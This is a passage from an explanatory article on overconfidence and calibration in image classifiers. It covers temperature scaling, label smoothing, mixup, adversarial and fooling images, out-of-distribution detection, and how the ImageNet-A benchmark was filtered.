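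- **Depth and width.** ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet, and also as they made its layers wider. A larger network can fit all its training photographs more easily, after which only higher confidence lowers the loss.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the values inside a network during training to keep them in a stable range. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate and worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues could not pinpoint why.
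- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, and designers of the time were using less of it than before. With more weight decay, a 110-layer ResNet became better calibrated, and calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

The results for size and weight decay match the cross-entropy account's predictions. But Guo and colleagues were careful not to claim causation, and most of these comparisons used one dataset, CIFAR-100.

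They also found that late in training, a 110-layer ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them rose. Suppose a network gets 71 of 100 photographs right, giving the correct class a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.1 on the other 29. Its average loss is 0.83. Later it gets 73 right, but now gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on those and 0.01 on the other 27. Its average loss rises to 1.25 because the 27 very confident errors add more to the total loss than the 29 milder ones did.

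Stopping training earlier only partly solves this. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into calibration error and "refinement" error, which is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the confidences. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. They recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and then correcting the confidences.

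Berta and colleagues also qualify the 2017 finding. Models that see a very large dataset only once are often well calibrated, while training with many passes, including fine-tuning pretrained models for a new task, still tends to produce miscalibration. This fits the account above, because in a single pass every example is new to the network, so training accuracy can't be much higher than accuracy on new data.

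### Overconfidence without excess parameters

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a neural network, can be overconfident even with plenty of data. Overconfidence therefore can't be blamed entirely on networks having enough parameters to memorise their training data. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of *d* input features and turns it into a probability with the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the two-class version of softmax.

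Their assumptions favour the classifier in most respects. The labels come from a logistic model, so the right weights exist, and the number of examples *n* is much larger than *d*. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and training does not penalise large weights. Bai and colleagues let *n* and *d* grow together while *d*/*n* approaches a small constant. In this limit the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so ten times as much data would cut the overconfidence to about a tenth.

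The reason is that finite data give slightly wrong weights. If **w** is the vector of true weights and **ŵ** the fitted one, with an angle θ between them, then the true frequency among cases with predicted probability *p* is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{w}\|}{\|\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|\mathbf{w}\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where *Z* is standard Gaussian noise. Estimation errors turn the fitted vector away from the true one and tend to make it longer, and both effects pull the true frequency towards one half. For example, suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted ones have length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle is 0.9. When the classifier gives a probability of 90%, the true frequency is only about 83%.

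Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples matched the theory closely. Bai and colleagues then tried logistic regression on 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10, each represented by 3,072 numbers. The classifier was still overconfident, although these photographs do not satisfy the Gaussian assumption. It was even more overconfident with artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, which ensured that the classifier had the correct form.

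Overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable, though. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, classical theory predicts that the small remaining error will be overconfidence about as often as underconfidence. Bai and colleagues also constructed an unusual replacement for σ that made the classifier underconfident, although in simulation this happened only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. Penalizing large weights has a much stronger effect. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) found that logistic regression goes from overconfident to underconfident as the penalty increases.

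So a model can be overconfident without having excess parameters. The theorem doesn't show how much of a deep network's overconfidence has the same cause. The CIFAR-100 ResNet did have excess parameters, and memorisation may explain much more of its 16.53% calibration error than this cause does.

### Correcting confidence with a temperature

If training makes the logits too large, the obvious repair is to shrink them. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before softmax:

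$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The procedure starts after training and leaves the network's weights fixed. The network computes logits for a set of labelled photographs held out from training, and a search finds the *T* that gives the lowest average loss on those photographs. The system then divides the logits of every new photograph by that *T*.

A hypothetical network sorts 1,000 held-out photographs into three classes. It gives each one a leading logit of 4 and two logits of 0, so its confidence is always 0.96, but it gets only 790 right, an accuracy of 0.79. Dividing the logits by a temperature of *T* = 1 changes nothing, and the average loss is 0.88. With *T* = 2 the logits become 2, 0 and 0, confidence drops to 0.79, and the loss falls to 0.66. With *T* = 4 confidence drops to 0.58, and the loss rises again to 0.76. The loss is lowest at a temperature very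 close to 2, where confidence equals accuracy.

The same loss that raised confidence during training now lowers it, because the network misclassifies 210 of the held-out photographs and each mistake adds more to the loss as the logits grow.

Dividing by a positive number keeps the classes in the same order, so the answers and the accuracy don't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes the rescaled model geometrically, as the closest to the original among all models with a required level of entropy, or spread in their probabilities. However, a temperature above one lowers the confidence of right answers along with wrong ones. Real networks can also be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, which a single temperature cannot fully correct.

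Temperature scaling nevertheless worked very well in 2017. Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own scaling factor, but the fitted factors were nearly identical, so a single shared factor could evidently correct most of the miscalibration in those networks. Temperatures below one raise confidence, so the method can also correct underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of the underconfident ConvNeXt on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016.

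Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test photographs all come from the same distribution. The temperature depends on how often the network was wrong on the held-out set, so if accuracy in the example later fell from 79% to 50% while the logits stayed the same, the corrected confidence would still be 0.79. Hekler and colleagues found that the correction helps less, and sometimes hurts, on strongly shifted images.

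### Changing the training target

Another approach is to stop training towards a probability of 1. Label smoothing replaces the usual target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, with

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where *K* is the number of classes and α is a small number such as 0.1. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each other class has 0.01. As *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) explains, training raises the probability of the correct class up to 0.91 and lowers it beyond that point.

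Increasing the logits therefore lowers the loss only up to a point. In the three-class example, smoothing with α = 0.1 gives targets of about 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The loss is 0.37 for logits of 2, 0 and 0, 0.30 if those logits are doubled, and 0.40 if they are tripled. It is lowest when the leading logit is about 3.3.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing could calibrate a network nearly as well as temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, smoothing reduced the ECE of a ResNet-56 from 0.150 to 0.024, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.021. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where smoothing reduced ECE from 0.071 to 0.035 and temperature scaling to 0.022.

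Mixup changes the photographs as well as the targets. It blends two random training photographs pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If λ is 0.7, a blend of a cat and a dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Training draws a new λ at random each time. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that training on these blends improved calibration on several datasets. When they blended the photographs but kept only the hard label of the photograph with the larger share, calibration did not improve. This suggests that the improvement comes more from the softened labels than from the extra variety of images.

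Both methods set the softness of the target before the network's accuracy is known. If a network trained towards 0.91 is about 91% confident on test photographs but gets 96% of them right, it is underconfident by about 5 points. Stronger settings increase the underconfidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues saw underconfidence when they made heavy blends more common. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that label smoothing increased the ECE of ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks, especially at α of 0.2 or more.

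The same technique can also help on one dataset and hurt on another. In *Co-Mixup* (2021), mixup reduced ECE from 5.9% to 1.2% on ImageNet but raised it from 3.9% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100, and the networks trained with mixup tended to be underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list regularisation and data augmentation, which include these methods, among the possible reasons recent networks are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they did not separate these effects from those of architecture and pretraining.

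## Why does confidence stay high on unfamiliar or altered images?

A softmax classifier assigns probabilities only to a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) calls this closed-set recognition and contrasts it with open-set recognition, in which a system must reject unknown objects. But a fixed list doesn't by itself make confidence high, since a network could give every class nearly the same probability.

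Nearly equal probabilities are rare in practice. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. A class therefore gets high confidence whenever its logit leads the others by a few units, whatever the reason for the lead. If nine of ten logits are zero, a leading logit of 3 gives a confidence of 69%, 5 gives 94%, and 7 gives 99%.

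Goodfellow and colleagues tested how much the closed list matters in a network that reads handwritten digits. They gave it 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. With softmax, the network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They then replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could reject all ten. The error rate fell to 68%, but the average confidence on those errors was still 87.9%. The closed list was therefore only part of the problem, since the network still gave high scores to many images of noise when it could reject every digit.

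### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that in networks built from ReLUs, a large family that includes ResNets, the gap between the leading logit and the others grows without limit far from the training data. ReLUs are units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Moving far from the data here means multiplying all of an input's pixel values by a large number α. For almost every input, confidence tends to 1 as α grows.

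The proof has four steps.

1. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network only computes weighted sums, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network has finitely many ReLUs and therefore finitely many patterns, which divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions.
2. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A ray from the origin therefore cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
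3. In that last region, the logit of class *k* is α**v**ₖ·*x* + *a*ₖ, where **v**ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed numbers. It is a straight line in α with slope **v**ₖ·*x*.
4. The class with the steepest slope, *k*\*, eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead keeps growing. Its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha(\mathbf{v}_k-\mathbf{v}_{k^*})\cdot x\,+\,a_k-a_{k^*}}}$$

Every exponent in the sum falls towards minus infinity as α grows, so the sum tends to 0 and the probability tends to 1.

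The proof requires that no region has two classes with identical weights **v**ₖ. Two slopes can then be equal only for exceptional choices of *x*, which is why the result holds for "almost every" input. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

A tiny network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes shows how this works. Its logits are max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) for class A and max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 6) for class B. The table follows the ray through the input (2, 1).

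| α | Input | Logit A | Logit B | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | A | 0.73 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 2 | 0 | A | 0.88 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | 3 | 3 | tie | 0.50 |
| 4 | (8, 4) | 4 | 6 | B | 0.88 |
| 5 | (10, 5) | 5 | 9 | B | 0.98 |
| 10 | (20, 10) | 10 | 24 | B | above 0.999999 |

The ray enters its last region at α = 2, where the second ReLU switches on. From there B's logit rises three times as fast as A's, and B's lead is 2α − 6. Confidence can fall along the way, as it does here to 0.50 at α = 3, where the logits are equal, but it then rises toward 1 as α grows. The condition excludes rays such as the one through (−1, 0), along which both ReLUs stay off, both classes have weights of zero, and confidence remains 0.50 at any distance.

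Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. In the example, confidence in B reaches 99% at α = 5.3 without scaling and at α = 7.6 with a temperature of 2.

Other kinds of classifier behave differently. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples *x*ₗ:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

The weights *c*ₖₗ come from training, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every training example all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the *K* classes about 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/*K* if the distance *r* to the nearest training example satisfies

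$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where *C* is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and *C* = 10, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 once *r* exceeds about 2.2.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network that made no errors on the random noise. But its units respond only near particular points, so it generalises poorly. When the researchers tried deeper RBF networks, those that resisted altered images could not fit their training data well.

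Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the theorem also doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside the network separately for each input and so keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, doesn't bound them, because its scale comes from the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation is enough to keep the expected output bounded for every input, although their proof covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, not softmax classifiers. Bounded logits can still give very high confidence. With ten classes, confidence is 99.96% when the top logit is 10 above each of the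 others.

### What the theorem leaves out

Hein and colleagues checked the prediction by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%, which it always did. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images, because some pixel values fell outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. When the researchers moved the values back into that range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Valid images can therefore get very high confidence too, although these were high-contrast noise.

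The pixel values of an ImageNet-A photograph lie in the same range as those of the training photographs, so the photograph is not far away in the theorem's sense. Multiplying those values mostly makes the picture brighter. Pearce and colleagues question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar. The problem is usually illustrated with a plot of a two-input network whose confidence rises towards the edges. They consider this misleading for images, because magnification is the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions but not in a photograph. The theorem describes a real weakness of ReLU networks, but it can't by itself explain the errors on ImageNet-A.

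### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on unfamiliar images within the normal pixel range. Its average confidence was 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on noise, where the ideal for ten classes is 0.10. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. They also adjusted noise images in 200 steps to raise the network's confidence, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.3, and average confidence on these images was 1.00.

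They tried two remedies, both of which add noise images to training. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each batch is noise, and the training loss has an extra term:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_k \ln p_k(Z)\Bigr]$$

The sum is the ordinary loss on the labelled photographs. The extra term is the logarithm of the confidence on a noise image *Z*, averaged over the noise. It is lowest when all classes get the same probability, and λ sets its weight.

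Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) goes further by searching the images around each noise image for one on which the network is especially confident, then training the network to be unsure about that one. The table gives the average confidence of the three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Images shown | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
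| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

Neither CEDA nor ACET made the network less accurate. CEDA worked perfectly on noise like that used in training but failed almost completely on optimised noise, which ACET handled well. Both also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, but had almost no effect on other photographs.

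ACET did lower confidence on some photographs. For a network trained on house numbers, it reduced the average confidence on classrooms from 0.72 to 0.15. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the training images, such as handwritten letters for a network trained on digits. If a network's only fault were high confidence in empty parts of the input space, training on noise should have helped with other photographs too. Its failure to do so suggests that those photographs contain something the network has learned to recognise.

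ACET doesn't remove the weakness the theorem describes either. It raised the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Familiar features without the object

A network can learn to associate a class with anything that often appears alongside it, such as the feeders in photographs of hummingbirds. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found that about 15% of the hummingbird photographs in ImageNet-1K clearly show a feeder and another 15% show part of one. Feeders of this kind appear in the training set only with the label "hummingbird", so relying on them never causes an error in training. Testing can also miss this reliance, because the test photographs come from the same source.

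This can produce a confident error because one strong feature can raise a logit even if the others are absent. Suppose the bird and the feeder each add 10 to the hummingbird logit, and the other 999 logits are zero. A photograph of both gives a logit of 20 and a confidence of almost 1. A photograph of the feeder alone gives a logit of 10, and the confidence is still 96%.

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such features by splitting each class's logit into separate contributions and checking what the strongest ones responded to. They found 322 misleading features in 233 of the 1,000 classes. They then searched nine million photographs for ones that showed the feature but not the object. Four networks all classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. In some photographs, a bee was sitting on the feeder, and the networks still chose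 "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet-1K class.

To test whether these features caused the errors, Neuhaus and colleagues removed their positive contributions from the logits of a trained ResNet-50. They measured how well the probability of a class separated photographs of the object from photographs of the misleading feature alone. The average AUROC over 100 classes rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. The network had evidently been using the features, but removing their contributions only partly fixed the problem.

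A larger training set also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. ImageNet-21K, a version of the dataset with about 21,000 classes, has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus. A ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K scored 0.80 on the same measure, while the same design scored 0.91 when trained first on ImageNet-21K.

Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of their four networks misclassified, so the collection shows that such errors happen but not how often. The AUROC scores also don't measure how high the confidence was. Still, this explanation fits ordinary photographs much better than the theorem does, and Hendrycks and colleagues also attribute errors on ImageNet-A to misleading colours, textures and backgrounds.

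### Fooling images

A search for images that a network classifies confidently can produce ones that people can't recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), an evolutionary algorithm randomly changed images and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in a chosen class. Within 50 rounds, it produced images that a digit network classified with 99.99% confidence, although no person would recognise a digit in them.

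ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. When it evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural photographs. The network was AlexNet, an earlier and much less accurate design than ResNet-50.

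The patterns often contained a few typical features of the class. An image classified as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and one classified as a starfish had the orange of the animal and the blue of the water. Many patterns repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tended to learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. The explanation for the bird feeder is similar, except that here an algorithm assembled the features.

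Their more general explanation is that a classifier learns boundaries between classes that divide up the whole space of possible images. The region classified as "baseball" can therefore be far larger than the area occupied by real photographs of baseballs, and an image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling any of those photographs.

One remedy is to add a "none of these" class. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class. When they searched for new images to fool the retrained network, its median confidence in them was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The remedy failed for the digit network, where new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. The researchers suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. A "none of these" class thus seems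 to help mainly with images that resemble the ones used to train it.

Fooling images show that confident errors exist, but they provide little evidence of how common such errors are, because the algorithm that generates them searches directly for images that the network classifies with high confidence.

### Small computed changes

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why small computed changes, like the one that turned "panda" into "gibbon", have such a large effect. They pointed to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which also lies behind the theorem on distant inputs. In symbols, their change to an image is

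$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr)$$

where *J* is the training loss for image *x* with label *y*, the gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows how that loss changes with each pixel value, and ε is the size of the step.

A purely linear score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values. By changing each value by ε so that all the effects on the score add up, the method can change the score by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and *m* = 0.01, the change is about 10.5. That is enough to move a class from far behind the others to far ahead. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.03, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. This explains why an image can look the same to a person and still get a very different answer.

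The resulting errors were confident. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, where people can still read the digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%, and the average confidence in the wrong labels was 96.6%.

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set. It reduced the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9% for Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network. The network was still highly confident when it was wrong, at 81.4% on average.

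*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained networks of the same designs. It measured overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered photographs. They were also less confident when they were right, so they were not always better calibrated on those photographs.

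Adversarial training may not explain all of the benefit, because some of the 71 networks were trained on extra data that their counterparts lacked. The benefit was also clearest for the kind of attack used in training. On another kind of altered image, the confidence of normally trained networks separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as that of adversarially trained networks.

Networks may also be more overconfident on ordinary photographs where small changes easily alter their predictions. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that networks tended to be most overconfident on the unaltered test images that were easiest to attack. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where networks were relatively well calibrated even on the most easily attacked images.

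### Why confidence often falls anyway

Softmax confidence usually falls on unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared networks' confidence on their own test images with their confidence on images from elsewhere.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
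| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 92% | 85% |

Average confidence was far too high in every row, but the ranking was good. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called this simple method a baseline that was not easy to beat.

Pearce and colleagues explained why it works. Call the list of features that enters the last layer **z**. A class's logit is high when **z** is large and points in the same direction as that class's weights. In trained networks, the directions of the different classes are spread out roughly evenly. If they are spread perfectly evenly and the weights all have length one, confidence is approximately

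$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\|\mathbf{z}\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)}}$$

where ‖**z**‖ is the length of **z** and θ is the angle between **z** and the nearest class direction. The length measures how strongly the image activates the features that the network has learned, and the cosine measures how familiar their combination is.

An unfamiliar image usually activates these features more weakly or in unusual combinations. Suppose a network has ten classes, and a familiar image's feature vector has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9. The network's confidence is then 99.96%. For an unfamiliar image with a length of 6 and a cosine of 0.5, confidence falls to 81%, which is still far above the ideal of 10%.

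An experiment by Pearce and colleagues supported the role of the class directions. They trained small networks on three kinds of digit, either fixing the last layer's weights in various arrangements or letting the network learn them. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but confidence separated digits from clothing well only when the weights were evenly spread or learned.

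They also showed a digit network more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns that received the highest confidence looked noisy but had recognisable traces of digits. This supports the idea that confidence depends on familiar features, and it explains why confidence can fail as a signal that an image is unfamiliar. Confidence stays high if the image happens to contain those features in a familiar combination.

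Pearce and colleagues estimated how often this happens by comparing softmax with a method that measures how closely **z** resembles the values seen in training. For ResNet-18 networks trained on five small datasets, softmax fell 11.6 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on average. They attributed 4.2 points to softmax itself, including the high confidence it gives to extreme values of **z**, and 7.4 points to overlap, where an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same **z** as a familiar one. The split varied widely, with overlap accounting for 17.5 points in the network trained on CIFAR-100 but only 1.5 in one trained on pictures of clothing. It assumes that the comparison method detects every difference in **z**. If the method misses some, the overlap estimate is too high.

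Networks pretrained on ImageNet did much better. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned them on five other datasets, such as satellite images and photographs of flowers, softmax reached an average AUROC of 99.5%, and overlap almost disappeared. A network that has learned more varied features is less likely to represent two different things in the same way. However, satellite images and flowers are also easy to tell apart.

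Ambiguous training data can also make low confidence a less reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, because the network may have learned to be unsure about many familiar images too. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes a test on ambiguous data in which a softmax-based measure of uncertainty took arbitrary values on unfamiliar images and could not separate them from familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues limit their conclusion to datasets with little ambiguity and to unfamiliar images from unrelated datasets, and warn that softmax confidence may work less well in other cases.

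## How were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O built?

Random noise and computed patterns can make a network confidently wrong, but cameras don't usually produce such images, so ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O test networks on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues selected them by adversarial filtering, a method borrowed from research on language.

### Adversarial filtering in language datasets

*SWAG* (2018) introduced adversarial filtering along with a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the caption of a video clip and four possible continuations, one of which is the real next caption. Wrong answers in such datasets often contain accidental giveaways, known as annotation artifacts, such as being unusually short or favouring certain words. A model can learn to spot these without understanding the question. To reduce the giveaways, the SWAG researchers generated more wrong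 endings than they needed and used a group of models to find the ones that were hard to tell from real captions.

*HellaSwag* (2019) describes the method as a loop. Each round splits the questions at random into a training part and a test part. A classifier learns from the training part to recognise false endings, and the procedure then replaces any in the test part that the classifier spots easily. After the last round, people remove any false endings that seem realistic. Because the split changes every round, the finished questions are hard however they are divided into training and test data.

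This loop takes a lot of computation because it trains a new model in every round, and it needs a surplus of wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of questions about which of two things a sentence refers to, introduced AFLite, an algorithm that takes less computation. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 questions, used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers, and discarded the 6,000. AFLite trains many simple linear classifiers on random subsets of those lists and records how often they answer each held-out question correctly. It then removes the most predictable questions and repeats the process. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied AFLite to existing datasets and found that it could remove examples with giveaways that nobody had identified beforehand.

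Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the language filters remove only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest, as co-creator Basart (2021) explains in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*. Suppose a model answers 80,000 of 100,000 questions correctly. If a filter removes the 20,000 easiest, the model gets 60,000 of the remaining 80,000 right, or 75%. If the filter keeps only the model's mistakes, its accuracy is zero.

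The filters used for language datasets also shape the training data, whereas ImageNet-A is only a test set. The networks tested on it have usually been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *HellaSwag* contrasts its approach with earlier work that made a test set adversarial by drawing it from a different distribution, and ImageNet-A is closer to that earlier work in this respect.

### How 81,413 dragonflies became 80

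Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A in five steps.

1. **Choosing 200 classes.** They wanted classes for which a mistake would be egregious. Taking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a network's faults than taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes, vague ones such as "spiral", common backdrops such as "valley", and things whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as the iPod. They also avoided overlaps. Of "honeycomb", "bee", "bee house" and "bee eater", only "bee" is in the set. By the count in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), the 200 classes comprise 77 organisms, 104 artefacts and 19 others.
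2. **Collecting photographs.** Most of the animals came from iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label sightings of wildlife. For objects, the researchers relied on user tags on Flickr, and they also used the search engine DuckDuckGo. The original ImageNet test set would have been too small, because some classes would have had no photographs left after filtering.
3. **Filtering with two ResNet-50s.** Both networks first trained on all of ImageNet-1K. The researchers then fine-tuned one of them on the 200 classes. They left the other unchanged but used only 200 of its 1,000 logits. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. If any crop received the correct label, the researchers deleted the photograph. They also deleted it if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
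4. **Limiting repeated mistakes.** Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others. The researchers kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion, so that the set would contain many kinds of error.
5. **Selecting by hand.** Graduate students memorised the classes and looked for photographs that showed a single, recognisable example of the right one. Labelling ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O took them several months.

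The dragonfly class shows how much each stage removed.

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| After a basic filter with ResNet-50 | 8,925 | 11% |
| Shortlist | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Selected by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The dragonfly shortlist had 1,452 photographs, with at most 15 for each wrong answer, so it must have covered at least 97 different wrong answers. The last stage left a lot of room for judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they could have chosen hundreds more photographs from this shortlist, and they may have reviewed over 1,000 for this one class.

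The 11% is not ResNet-50's error rate on dragonflies. The filter still deletes a photograph if the network recognises the dragonfly in most crops but misses it in one, so it keeps fewer photographs than a single ordinary prediction gets wrong. Users may also have mislabelled some of the photographs it kept.

### Evidence of a shift

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how far ImageNet-A is from ordinary ImageNet photographs with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which researchers mostly use to judge computer-generated images. It passes two sets of images through Inception, another image network, and compares the features that come out. If the features of the two sets have averages **μ**₁ and **μ**₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance is

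$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It is zero if both sets have the same averages and covariances.

The distance between ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet photographs is about 50, compared with about 1 between two ordinary ImageNet sets. This is good evidence of a shift, but it doesn't show what changed. Inception is also an image classifier, so whatever caused ResNet-50 to misclassify the selected photographs may also give them unusual Inception features. Part of the distance could therefore come from the selection rather than the change of source.

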